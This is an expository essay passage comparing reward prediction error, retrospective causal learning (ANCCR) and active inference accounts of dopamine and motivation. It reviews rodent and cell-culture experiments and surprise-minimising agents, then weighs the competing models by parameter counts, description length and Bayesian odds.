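Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, used sensory preconditioning, in which rats first learn that one neutral cue comes before another, and only later that one of the cues predicts food. Nothing has any value in the first stage, so an error signal that tracked only value would stay at 0. But dopamine release tracked the rats' errors in predicting the neutral cues, and in the second stage it tracked their errors in predicting reward.

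Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, artificially activated dopamine neurons while rats were learning about cues. The rats learned to associate the cues with the events that followed, whether or not those events were rewarding. The cues did not become attractive in themselves, which they should have if dopamine adds value to whatever came before it.

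Both results are a problem for a model-free learner, whose dopamine signal should carry only value. A model-based reward learner also has to learn which events follow which, so it can use such errors too. But it still needs a value for water to decide whether to get some.

### Dopamine as confidence

According to active inference, dopamine instead signals precision, which is roughly how confident the animal is that its plan will lead to what it wants. Precision multiplies each plan's expected free energy, so doubling the precision from 1 to 2 raises the rat's chance of going left from 79% to about 93%.

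This interpretation also fits the 1997 recordings. A cue that announces juice raises the monkey's confidence, juice that arrives on time leaves it unchanged, and juice that fails to arrive lowers it.

Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes*, scanned people's brains during a game. Players could accept a low offer or wait for a high one, but they risked losing everything if they waited too long. In a Bayesian comparison, a model based on minimising surprise explained the choices better than models based on maximising utility. Activity in the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons also followed that model's trial-by-trial estimates of precision.

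The result is hard to interpret because confidence in getting a good outcome and expected reward usually rise together. Another problem is that the scanner tracks dopamine neurons' activity only indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. A more decisive experiment would change the players' confidence in their plan while keeping the expected reward constant.

A third proposal is that dopamine signals the size of an error regardless of its direction. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020) reviews theories of this kind, which give dopamine a role in modelling the world in general. If a rat expects water on the left with 80% probability, a drink there is an error of +0.2 and a dry spout an error of −0.8. A signal that ignored direction would be four times as large for the dry spout. The neurons that Schultz and his co-authors described instead fired less when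 juice was missing, although other dopamine neurons may behave differently.

### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, doubt that dopamine carries a reward prediction error at all. They propose that an animal learns by looking back. When it gets a drink, it checks what came before, and estimates how often drinks follow a tone from how often a tone precedes a drink:

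P(drink | tone) = P(tone | drink) × P(drink) / P(tone)

Suppose a mouse hears 100 tones and gets 10 drinks, each just after a tone. P(tone | drink) is then 1. Drinks are a tenth as common as tones, so the chance that a tone leads to a drink is 0.1. In this model, known as ANCCR, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its causes.

Jeong and her co-authors ran eleven tests in which the two theories made different predictions. They measured dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens in mice, where the evidence for reward prediction errors is strongest. In the first test, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar solution at random times, about 12 seconds apart on average. The standard theory predicted that the response would start high, because the mice had no reason to expect sugar, and then fall slightly as they came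 to expect it in that place. ANCCR predicted that the response would start low and rise, because it depends on how often the mouse has had sugar before. The response rose in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't seem to be slowly acquiring a taste for sugar.

These were the other ten tests:

| Test | Reward prediction error predicts | ANCCR predicts | Result |
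|---|---|---|---|
| A longer wait since the last random drop | Smaller response to sugar | Larger response | Larger |
| A tone 3 seconds before sugar | Dopamine response and licking develop together | Dopamine response develops well before licking | Dopamine first |
| The delay grows from 3 to 9 seconds | Weaker response to the tone | Little change | No significant change |
| The old 3-second mark passes without sugar | A dip | No dip | No dip |
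| The tone no longer brings sugar | Response to the tone disappears along with licking | Response outlasts licking | It outlasted licking |
| Extra sugar arrives between tones | No change, if only the time from tone to sugar counts | Response to the tone falls quickly | It fell faster than when sugar stopped |
| A second tone sounds during the wait for sugar | A negative response | A smaller positive response | Smaller but positive |
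| Learning about a tone, followed by a delay | The response moves gradually back from sugar to tone | No gradual movement | No gradual movement |
| Two cues in a row before sugar | The response to the later cue grows first | Both grow together, then separate | Together, then separate |
| Researchers suppress dopamine from the second cue until the sugar | No learned licking, and a negative response to the first cue | Slower learning, and a positive response | All the mice learned, with a positive response |

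This record is impressive, but the predictions in the second column depend on conventional assumptions about what the animal treats as a state. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that a reward theorist can choose other states, and that this freedom currently makes the theory unfalsifiable. The choice of state also determined whether expected free energy and reward disagreed in the three-armed maze.

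In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) added extra rewards between the trials of a tone task for mice. The mice licked less at the tone, and their dopamine response to it fell, when the extra rewards came without warning. Neither changed when another cue came before the extra rewards. ANCCR doesn't easily explain this difference, since in both cases the mice got many rewards that the original tone hadn't preceded.

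Qian and colleagues found that temporal difference learning could explain the results if the time between trials has a value of its own. The dopamine response to a tone is then the rise in value when the tone sounds. If the time between trials has a value of 0 and the tone has a value of 0.9, the response is 0.9. Unannounced drinks might raise the value of the time between trials to 0.3, which cuts the response to 0.6. Announced drinks raise it less, because a cue and a delay always come before the drink.

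Other evidence favours ANCCR. In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024) weakened the link between a cue and a reward for rats and found that ANCCR fitted the rats' dopamine signals better than a standard reward model did.

Even if ANCCR is right, it replaces the error signal in reward theories with a different way of learning but still relies on something like an innate reward. Some events, such as sugar, must be important to the animal from the start, or it would have no reason to look for the causes of sugar rather than those of a draught.

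### Learning from fewer drinks

Experimenters can also use the learning rate to compare the theories. In the basic reward equation, this rate does not depend on the time between rewards, so a mouse that gets ten times as many drinks in an hour should learn much more in that hour.

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that it doesn't. Thirsty mice heard a short tone and then got sugar solution, with different intervals between trials:

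| Interval | Average trials before the mice licked at the tone |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 |
| 60 seconds | 94 |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 |

Multiplying each interval by its number of trials gives about an hour and a half in every case. Removing nine out of ten drinks did not change how long learning took. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after about 36 trials at the 60-second interval and 3.6 at the 600-second interval.

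ANCCR implies this rule. It updates its backward-looking estimate only when a reward arrives, but updates the overall rates of tones and drinks continuously. For the formula to work, the estimate and the rates have to cover the same stretch of past time, so an animal that gets rewards less often has to learn more from each one. The rule did not hold at an interval of an hour, where it predicted learning in 1.3 trials but the mice needed 3.6.

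Burke and colleagues also found evidence against two rival explanations. The first was that a long wait teaches mice to expect nothing from the box itself, which makes the tone stand out. But mice that got six closely spaced trials and then sat in the box for another 55 minutes still learned slowly. The second was that mice with long intervals between trials value sugar more because they get fewer treats. If so, two helpings of chocolate milk between trials should have slowed their learning, but they still learned in about 12 trials, less than half the number expected if all rewards counted.

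A formal comparison of models used the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and gives better models lower scores. ANCCR scored best at 347.2, while an ordinary temporal difference model scored 445.5. Adjusting the temporal difference model's learning rate to follow the interval lowered its score to 352.7. This closed most of the gap, though the remaining difference still favours ANCCR by about 16 to 1. The experiment is thus strong evidence against a fixed learning rate but much weaker evidence against reward prediction errors.

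*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) reports a more distinctive result. Mice learned that each of two tones brought sugar half the time. Some then heard the first tone without sugar until they stopped licking, and when it brought sugar again, they relearned within a few trials. Others had trials of the first tone without sugar, mixed with rewarded trials of the second. These mice relearned as slowly as they had originally learned, and 40% never relearned.

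According to ANCCR, the memory that drinks follow the first tone can change only when a drink arrives, so playing the tone without a drink leaves the memory intact, while giving drinks without the tone erases it. Some reward theorists think instead that memories survive because the animal infers it is in a new situation and stores what it learns there separately.

To tell these explanations apart, the researchers gave a third group five daily sessions of the first tone without sugar. These mice heard the second tone with sugar only on later days. By then they should have attributed the missing sugar to a new situation, which should have protected their memory of the first tone. But they also relearned it slowly. In a similar experiment, suppressing dopamine neurons when the sugar arrived protected the memory. These results favour learning triggered by rewards, but they come from the laboratory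 that developed ANCCR, so independent replications would be useful.

### A dopamine signal that ignores value

If repetition alone strengthens a habit, the error signal is the difference between what an animal did and how strongly it was disposed to do it. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) looked for this action prediction error in mice in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*.

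Each mouse poked its nose into a central port, heard a burst of tones, and went left or right depending on whether most of the tones were high or low. A correct choice earned a reward. The researchers recorded dopamine in the ventral striatum, where they expected reward prediction errors, and in the tail of the striatum, where dopamine mostly accompanies movement.

As the mice learned, their choices became more predictable, so the action error should have shrunk. The response to the movement in the tail of the striatum did shrink, while the ventral striatum's response to the sound grew, as a reward error should. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement became less predictable and the response in the tail increased. An unexpectedly large or small reward changed the signal in the ventral striatum but did not significantly change it in the tail.

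The researchers then stimulated dopamine release in the tail on one side of the brain, on trials where the sound favoured the opposite port. Over a session, the mice became more likely to choose that port. The average shift was about 1.5 standard deviations at the lower laser power and 2.1 at the higher. Similar stimulation of the ventral striatum had no significant effect. When the mice could choose freely without sounds, they came to favour a port that brought ventral stimulation, but not one that brought tail stimulation. They also did not prefer places where they had received tail stimulation. These results would be hard to explain if the tail signal were a form of reward.

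Greenstreet and colleagues also simulated a learner that used only action errors. It never learned the task, because it started by choosing at random and then strengthened both choices equally. A learner with both kinds of error learned faster than one with reward errors alone. Similarly, silencing neurons in the tail had little effect on mice early in training, and the effect began to grow consistently once they were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time.

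This is good evidence that value-free habit learning occurs, as Miller and colleagues proposed, and that it isn't enough for an animal to find the reward in the first place. However, the tail signal is noisy. Task events explained only about 5.5% of its variation, compared with 31.3% in the ventral striatum, and the tail also responds to threats. An inference theorist can also accept the result by treating the strength of a habit as a prior belief about what the animal will do, an interpretation that Greenstreet and colleagues mention.

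### Neurons that play Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues tried to teach neurons to play a simple version of the video game Pong without food, water or dopamine (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, 2022). They grew human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes. Electrical pulses signalled the position of the ball, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. After every hit, the neurons received the same brief pulse, and after every miss, they received about four seconds of stimulation at random places and times.

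The free energy principle predicts that the neurons will change their activity to avoid the unpredictable stimulation, which they can do only by hitting the ball. Kagan and colleagues reported signs of learning within five minutes. Cultures that played without this feedback didn't show the same improvement.

The effect was small. The cultures averaged only around one hit per rally, and the paddle appears to cover nearly half the side of the screen. A paddle that hits each ball with probability p averages p/(1 − p) hits before it misses. Hitting half the balls by luck therefore gives an average of one, and hitting 54.5% of them raises it to 1.2. A 20% improvement in rally length can be statistically reliable and still reflect very little skill.

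A reward theorist could easily argue instead that the random stimulation acted as a punishment. The stimulation after a miss was stronger than the pulse after a hit and lasted about forty times as long, so the neurons may have adapted to avoid its intensity. A simple rule could produce the same adaptation without reward or prediction, for instance if a long burst of stimulation disrupted whatever pattern of activity came just before it.

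One could test whether the neurons avoid surprise or intense stimulation by making the feedback after a hit strong, long and perfectly regular, and the feedback after a miss weak, brief and random. If they avoid surprise, they should learn to hit the ball; if they avoid intense stimulation, they should learn to miss it. Even then, a reward theorist could assign a reward of −1 to unpredictability, which would again restate the inference theory.

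Much of the published criticism concerned the paper's language. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) objected to applying words such as "sentience" to these cultures. *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency in a Simulated Gameworld* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2024) later reported that cultures improved more than standard reinforcement learning programs did when both had the same small amount of play. Kagan was a co-author, so this isn't an independent replication. The result also doesn't show that the cultures learn by minimising surprise.

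### Agents that avoid surprise

Simulations can show what behaviour a principle produces on its own, though not how animals work. The best-known early test is *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019). Its agents kept a running model of the situations they had met in an episode, and at each step they got a reward equal to the log probability of their current situation under that model. They were ordinary reinforcement learners whose reward was the negative of their surprise.

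The agents learned several useful skills without any reward for the task. In Tetris, they cleared rows, which kept the board looking much the same. In a shooting game they learned to dodge fireballs, and simulated humanoids learned not to fall over. An agent that does nothing in these worlds soon ends up somewhere unfamiliar, because the blocks keep falling and the fireballs keep coming, so staying in familiar situations takes skill.

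In a stable world, an agent can keep its surprise low by doing nothing, which is the dark-room problem. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Castanyer and colleagues (2024) found that minimising surprise helped in chaotic environments and maximising it helped in quiet ones, but neither worked everywhere. Their agent tries both and switches to whichever gives it more control over how unpredictable its surroundings are. It learned skills in both kinds of environment.

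Surprise minimisation can replace a task reward when the world is disruptive enough. It explains animal behaviour in general less well, because a rat with a full stomach and a quiet burrow still goes exploring. An inference theorist has to add a preference for information or some fixed predictions about the body to explain this.

### Reaching for a sticker

Those predictions needn't all be innate. In *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025) modelled how infants might come to reach for something on their skin without being rewarded. They note that removing external reward doesn't by itself explain where goals come from, because active inference agents usually start with fixed preferences.

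Their simulated infant instead has a "self-prior", a learned estimate of how probable each combination of sensations is. The researchers separate sensations that matter for survival, which can keep fixed preferences, from harmless ones such as the feel of a bare arm. Among the harmless sensations, the infant comes to prefer those it has usually felt. When a sticker appears on its left arm, the sensation doesn't match this preference, and the infant reaches for the sticker with its right hand.

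Suppose the infant's arm has been bare 99% of the time. Feeling a sticker then has a surprise of 4.61 nats, compared with 0.01 nats for feeling nothing, so a plan that might remove the sticker scores much better than lying still. If the sticker stays on until the infant has felt it half the time, both sensations have a surprise of 0.69 nats and the infant no longer has a motive to remove it.

An infant may reach for a sticker to restore what it usually feels, or because the sticker is new and interesting. To test these explanations, researchers could give infants soft wristbands to wear for several weeks and then take them off. If the first explanation is right, the infants should try to get the wristbands back, or at least reach for their bare wrists. If the second is right, a familiar wristband should attract them less than a new one.

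Kim and colleagues report that the simulated infant reaches spontaneously, so their model shows that a goal can come from experience alone, though not that real infants get their goals this way. Like the agents in *SMiRL*, the simulated infant prefers what is familiar, and a reward theorist could describe this preference as a reward equal to the log probability of each sensation. The model also shares a weakness with other agents that learn to prefer whatever is common, since it implies that an infant with a persistent rash would come to want the rash.

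### Correcting a false belief

Abram Demski has proposed a more direct experimental test of the preference for confirmed predictions. He was responding to the suggestion that active inference should bias people towards proving their own beliefs right, even when this harms them. Demski doubts that everyday examples are good evidence for this, because social animals often benefit from looking as if they were right all along. He therefore suggests looking for the bias in animals that don't live in groups.

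The experimenter gives an animal false feedback on a task, so that it thinks it is doing worse than it is, and then corrects the feedback. If the animal wants to confirm its predictions, it should first go back to where it thought it was, whereas if it wants to succeed, it should continue from where it really is.

In one of Demski's examples, the animal has to raise its paw as high as possible. Suppose the paw is at 8 centimetres but the feedback indicates 5. When the feedback jumps to 8, an animal that was trying to make its belief true should lower its paw towards 5 before raising it again.

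Demski points out that an animal might lower its paw just to save effort, because it has learned that it is doing better than it thought and further effort may no longer seem worthwhile. Varying the false reading could test this. An animal that is only saving effort should settle at about the same height whether the false reading was 3, 5 or 7, while one that is restoring what it believed should lower its paw towards the number it saw.

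In his other example, the animal pushes an object to a target on the floor while getting false information about where the object is. After the correction, the animal might return to where it had thought the object was. But it may do this because it knows a reliable route from there and prefers that route to a shorter one it has never tried. To rule this out, the experimenter could train the animal equally well on routes from the object's believed and actual locations.

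The test also depends on the version of active inference. In the simple model with two precisions, suppose the animal has a weak fixed prediction of 10 centimetres, with a ninth of the precision of its senses. A reading of 5 then gives an estimate of 5.5. When the reading jumps to 8, action pulls the paw down towards 5.5 until the estimate catches up with the reading, then gently upwards. The paw dips only if the animal acts faster than it updates its estimate.

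If the fixed prediction has nine times the precision of the senses, the false reading gives an estimate of 9.5. The correction to 8 still leaves the paw below that estimate, so the animal keeps raising it. A strongly motivated animal would therefore look like a reward maximiser even if it worked entirely by prediction. Versions with separate preferences also predict that the animal will keep moving towards the goal, so not finding the dip would be evidence only against the version that predicts it.

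## The complexity each model adds

When experiments can't rule out either of two models, theorists usually prefer the simpler one, and in this dispute both sides claim theirs is simpler. Inference theorists say they explain perception and action with one principle where others use two. Their critics reply that this one principle requires many assumptions. Both claims can be true, because people who call a model "simpler" may be counting any of at least four things.

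### Principles, mental states, parameters and bits

One way to compare the models' complexity is to count the principles each one needs. In the dialogue about the dark room by Friston and colleagues, Friston claims that no principle is needed besides minimising free energy. A model-based reward learner needs at least two, one for learning what the maze is like and another for choosing a turn, though Silver and colleagues would derive the first from the second.

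One can also count the kinds of mental state in each theory. A theory in which every mental state is a prediction has one kind, and a theory with beliefs and desires has two. Junker and colleagues regard the preference distribution in active inference as a desire, so by their count active inference also has two.

Statisticians count adjustable parameters, the numbers a modeller can change to make a model fit the data. The β in the softmax rule is one of these.

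Finally, one can count the bits it takes to write a model down in a fixed language. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, connects this measure with Dennett's view that a sequence is random if no rule shorter than the sequence can generate it. A list of a hundred left or right turns takes 100 bits, at one bit per turn. If the rat always goes left, the rule "left, a hundred times" is much shorter.

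The first three counts already disagree about the rat at the junction. The last column assumes that the rat knows the odds:

| Model | Principles | Kinds of mental state | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, with a model of the maze | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Predictions only | 1 | 1 | Unclear without a way to choose a turn |
| Expected free energy | 1 or 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Repeat a successful turn, otherwise switch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
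| Any rule with four internal states | 0 | 0 | Up to 52 |

The four-state rule attributes no beliefs or desires to the rat, but it has by far the most parameters to fit, 52 in total. Four are the probabilities of going left, one for each state. The other 48 determine which state comes next, with three probabilities for each of the 16 combinations of state, turn and outcome.

The theory with only predictions has the shortest list of mental states, partly because it omits both a planner and a learned prediction of the rat's own movements from every situation. The rat would need one or the other, as the car on the hill does. The expected free energy account has one or two principles, depending on whether one counts expected free energy as a separate quantity from variational free energy.

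The inference model has two adjustable numbers, the preference for water and the precision. As Sober explains, one can't compare models by their parameters unless the data pick out a single best value for each parameter. For example, infinitely many straight lines fit a single data point perfectly. The two-armed maze has this problem because the rat's choices there can't separate the strength of its preference from the precision. A modeller with data only from this maze must fix one of the numbers, which leaves the model with one parameter, like the reward model.

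### Does it matter what kind of state a model adds?

Many researchers follow a rule set out by the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan in 1894: don't attribute a higher mental faculty to an animal if a lower one would explain its behaviour. Sober thinks this is the wrong way to measure complexity, and bases his view on a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. A model with more parameters generally fits the existing data better, but partly by matching accidents of the sample, which makes it worse at predicting new data. Under fairly general assumptions, one can estimate how well a model will predict by taking the logarithm of the probability its best-fitting version gives to the data and subtracting the number of parameters.

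This formula does not depend on what the parameters describe or how many causes there are. If a hundred genes each add the same amount to an animal's chance of surviving, the model needs only two parameters, a baseline and the amount per gene.

Adding a kind of mental state to a model can even reduce its number of parameters. Sober's example comes from experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for food. The low-ranking chimpanzee tended to take food that an opaque barrier hid from the dominant one, but it didn't favour food behind a transparent barrier. It was also more likely to take food if the dominant chimpanzee had been absent when the experimenters placed the food.

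If the low-ranking chimpanzee has beliefs about what its rival has seen, two probabilities cover all of these results: how often it takes food that it thinks its rival saw, and how often it takes food that it thinks its rival didn't see. If it has beliefs only about barriers and about who was present, Sober's version of the model needs six probabilities, in three pairs. The comparison assumes that the circumstances completely determine what the chimpanzee believes. Otherwise each model would need more numbers, which couldn't be estimated from the data.

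*Snipping or Editing?* explains that both sides of the chimpanzee debate appeal to parsimony. One side explains many behaviours with a single hypothesis, while the other explains them without positing a mental state.

Similarly, in the case of the rat and the foul water, a theory with only predictions has one fewer kind of mental state, but it needs either Klein's long list of exceptions or a planner. By Sober's standard, removing a kind of mental state is worthwhile only if it doesn't require more parameters elsewhere.

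### One drive or nine links

In 1959 the psychologist Neal Miller defended the concept of thirst with a similar count. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution, and can then measure how much the rat drinks, how fast it presses a lever for water, and how much bitter quinine in the water it takes to stop the rat drinking.

A theory that links each of three treatments directly to each of three effects needs nine links. If the treatments all act on thirst, and thirst produces all the effects, it needs only six. With two treatments and two effects, the theory needs four links either way, so adding a drive doesn't reduce the number. With ten of each, the drive reduces the number from a hundred to twenty. In *Motivational constructs*, Scarantino calls the step from observed causes and effects to a variable between them "black-box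 inference".

Because the simpler model sends everything through one drive, it predicts that two treatments that increase drinking by the same amount will also have the same effect on lever pressing and on tolerance of quinine. Suppose each hour without water makes a rat drink an extra 0.5 millilitres and press the lever an extra 3 times a minute. If a gram of dry food makes the rat drink an extra 1 millilitre, the food must also add 6 presses a minute. With nine separate links, the food could add any number of presses.

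Counting links slightly overstates the number of parameters in the drive model, because a drive has no natural unit. Doubling every number leading into thirst and halving every number leading out of it changes no prediction. If each link is a simple multiplier, as here, the drive model with three treatments and three effects has five adjustable numbers, not six. With two of each, it has three, compared with four for the direct links. So a single drive makes a testable claim even in this second case, where Miller's count gives both models the same number of links.

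Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, argues that one treatment may be enough to test for an intervening variable such as thirst if the experimenter measures two effects. Suppose twelve hours without water makes half of a group of rats thirsty. Thirsty rats have a 90% chance of pressing the lever and a 90% chance of drinking bitter water, and the others have a 10% chance of each. Then 41% of the rats will do both. If the treatment acted on the two behaviours separately, and half of the rats still did each one, only 25% would do both. Another shared cause, such as general vigour, could also produce the 41% figure. Sober had already proposed a procedure for testing models with and without such a variable in *Black box inference* (1998).

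Neal Miller found that his measures of thirst didn't agree perfectly, and measures of hunger agreed even less. In 1950 he and two colleagues reported that rats with damage to part of the hypothalamus ate more than normal rats, but worked less hard for food and gave up sooner when it tasted bitter. A single level of hunger can't explain both results, because it would have to be both higher and lower than normal. The amount an animal eats or drinks must therefore depend on something else as well, and each added factor brings back some of the links that a single variable had removed. If each of the three treatments also had its own direct effect on drinking, the six links would become nine again.

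Miller's argument supports a shared variable for thirst, but it doesn't favour reward over prediction. Thirst can set the value of a drink in a reward model, be the gap between predicted and sensed hydration in an inference model, or be a gauge on a water tank in a rule-following machine. All three need only six links. Counting links also doesn't show what the variable is. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) noted that Hull didn't explicitly distinguish an intervening variable from a hypothetical entity. Murayama and Jach complain that naming a drive doesn't explain how it works, and this applies to thirst too until physiologists supply the details.

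### What the rat wants, in bits

Replacing the reward mechanism with a preference distribution saves little space. Suppose the rat can distinguish 16 outcomes, and the model uses 4 bits, enough for 16 levels, to record how much the rat wants each one. A table of rewards then takes 64 bits. A preference distribution takes about 60, because its probabilities must add up to 1, so the last can be calculated from the other 15.

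The reward theorist can make the same small saving. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which turn the rat takes, so the theorist can set the reward for a dry spout to 0 and store only the other fifteen numbers, which also takes 60 bits.

A short program can use the exponential formula to convert either table into the other. The program's length depends on the programming language, but it doesn't grow with the number of outcomes. For 16,000 outcomes, each table takes about 64,000 bits, and the program is the same one used for 16 outcomes.

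Both tables can also be much shorter if the rat's wants have a pattern. Suppose the 16 outcomes are the combinations of four yes-or-no features: water or no water, left or right, light or dark, noisy or quiet. If the rat cares only about water, the modeller needs 2 bits to pick out that feature and 4 bits to say how much it matters. The same 6 bits specify a preference distribution, such as one that gives 9/80 to each of the eight outcomes with water and 1/80 to each of the others.

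The 2009 model's firm prediction contains the same sort of information as a reward function. To make the model predict a hydration of 100, the modeller has to set two numbers, the predicted level and its precision. A reward theorist could use the same two numbers to define a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from 100.

The rule that repeats successful turns needs fewer bits because it can't represent a preference for one success over another. It still has to classify each of the 16 outcomes as a success or a failure, which takes 16 bits.

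A model without a reward module still needs information about what the rat wants. The modeller has to put that information in the preferences, the fixed predictions or the rule.

### The differences that remain

A reward model and an inference model with the same goals can still differ in how the rat learns and plans, how much it values information and how it sets its precision.

A reward learner with a learning rate of 0.1 always moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest result. A Bayesian rat that starts out treating every possible chance of water as equally likely moves its estimate a third of the way after its first visit, but only a twelfth of the way after its tenth. Because its updates shrink, the Bayesian rat adapts more slowly than the reward learner if the odds change late in training. But a model-based reward learner can also estimate the odds in the Bayesian way.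 The modeller has to choose a number for either method, the learning rate for the first or the strength of the initial belief for the second.

Planners differ mostly in how much computation they need. In Torresan and colleagues' grid, an agent planning four steps ahead, with four possible moves at each step, had 256 sequences to score. An agent that works backwards from the last step evaluates four moves from each of nine squares at each step, or 144 moves in total. With ten steps, the first agent has over a million sequences to score and the second has 360 moves to evaluate. This difference matters greatly for a brain but hardly affects the length of the model, since a few lines of code can describe either planner. Either planner can use rewards or preferences.

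Active inference looks simpler in its treatment of information. Expected free energy gives a nat of information the same weight as a nat of preference. To model a curious rat, a reward theorist has to add a bonus for information and choose its weight, which is one more adjustable parameter.

The advantage holds only if the precision is fixed. If the modeller doubles the precision and halves the strength of the preference, water has the same influence on the rat's choices as before, but information has twice as much. Adjusting the precision is then equivalent to adjusting the weight of the bonus, and the two models have the same number of parameters.

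The three-armed maze shows the effect. If the hidden state is water or no water, a rat with a preference of 0.9 and a precision of 1 chooses the certain arm 43% of the time. With a preference of 0.75 and a precision of 2, it does so only 31% of the time, because it can learn more from the other arms. The two rats were indistinguishable at the original junction, so an experimenter would need the third arm to estimate both preference and precision.

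### Are the priors free?

Abram Demski would also like a single theory of how agents form beliefs and choose actions, but he thinks active inference unifies the two in the wrong way and has "too many degrees of freedom". He would initially give it some credit for simplicity, but argues that it should lose that credit if the simplest versions turn out to be wrong and someone has to add goals to fix them.

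Clark is much more sympathetic, but in the dialogue by Friston and colleagues he also worries that the theory accommodates too much. He accepts that free energy minimisation constrained the evolution of every feature of an animal, alongside many accidents of history, but rejects the stronger claim that showing how the animal minimises free energy can explain everything about it. Thornton adds that the principle can't explain those other influences, although it depends on them. To put their worry in terms of bits, if it takes 10,000 bits to write down a rat's priors, it hardly matters whether the general principle takes 100 or 200.

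Friston said in an interview that the free energy principle "cannot be falsified", and compared it to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics. Hamilton's principle gives the path of a planet or a pendulum only after someone has specified the energies involved, and if the prediction fails, physicists conclude that the specification was wrong. Using a principle this way is legitimate, but a statement that fits every possible observation gains no support from any of them, so the success of particular models isn't evidence that the principle is true.

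The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who defends the principle, compares it to the theory of evolution. People can invent an adaptive story for almost any trait, and someone once did so as a hoax to explain why gentlemen prefer blondes. Evolutionary theory survives because plenty of solid evidence also supports it. Hohwy concedes that a theorist can likewise invent priors for any behaviour, so he asks for independent evidence of a prior before anyone uses it as an explanation. For example, experiments suggest that people expect light to come from above and objects to move fairly slowly. Researchers can then use those priors to explain something else.

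This is a good standard, and thirst meets it. Physiologists can measure dehydration without watching what a rat chooses, and a rat that stays dehydrated dies, so a theorist has reason to include a firm prediction of hydration in the model before seeing any behaviour. The theorist has no such evidence for including a prediction that one will give to charity.

Hohwy also thinks that evidence could refute the principle. On his account, descending signals in the brain's hierarchy have to predict both the signals from lower levels and how precise those signals will be. If neuroscientists found that the descending signals carried no information about precision, he would consider the whole principle false. But given what Friston says, Friston's followers seem more likely to give up that theory of the brain and keep the principle. Hohwy's other potential counterexample is a thing that stays within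 a limited range of states without adjusting itself or acting. A rock does that, so he suggests limiting the principle to creatures that move around within their range of states.

The better reply to the charge is that specific models built on the principle can fail. Suppose an experimenter estimates a rat's preference for water in the two-armed maze, fixes the precision at 1, and then opens the third arm. If the hidden state is whether there is water, the expected free energy model and the reward model predict different rates of choosing the certain arm, and a few hundred visits could be enough to distinguish them. The test works only if the theorist has to choose the hidden state in advance, because the two models make the same prediction when the hidden state is the chosen arm.

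Reward theorists have just as much freedom. They can write a reward to match any rule, but specifying that reward takes at least as many bits as specifying the rule. They can also redefine the animal's states when a prediction about dopamine fails, as Jeong and colleagues acknowledged. Hohwy's standard applies to them too. If a theorist says that a drink is worth twice as much to a rat as a pellet, they should have evidence for that number besides the choices it is supposed to explain.

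Sober shows how a parameter count can penalise this freedom. Suppose someone heats a kettle and records its temperature and pressure in two batches of readings. One straight line for all the readings, with an error term, has three adjustable numbers, while a separate line for each batch makes six. The separate lines will fit the readings better but may well predict new ones worse. Similarly, a theorist who fits a preference and a precision afresh in each of five mazes uses ten numbers, as does one who fits a reward and a β each time. A theorist who estimates two numbers in the first maze and keeps them for the other four uses only two.

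## How to weigh models that fit the same behaviour

A theorist who knows that one model is shorter than another still has to decide how much that should count, and how much evidence would outweigh it. Bayes' rule in its odds form puts both on the same scale:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare how probable the two models were before anyone saw the data, and the likelihood ratio compares how probable each model made the data. If one model gave a rat's choice a 60% chance and the other gave it 30%, the likelihood ratio is 2, so observing that choice doubles the odds in favour of the first model.

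### A ten-bit head start

Prior odds can be set by description length, with each extra bit halving a model's prior probability. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, presents much the same rule in terms of data compression. The best hypothesis H minimises L(H) + L(D|H), the bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the bits needed to record the data D with its help. If a hypothesis gives the data a probability P, recording them takes −log₂ P bits. Shortening the hypothesis by one bit therefore reduces the total as much as doubling the probability it gives the data.

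Suppose the inference model of the rat is 10 bits shorter than the reward model. This is a generous assumption, since a table of preferences and a table of rewards take almost the same space. The inference model then starts with odds of 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. At the original junction, both models give the left turn a probability of 0.789, so the likelihood ratio is 1 whichever way the rat turns, and the odds stay at 1,024 to 1 even after a million visits.

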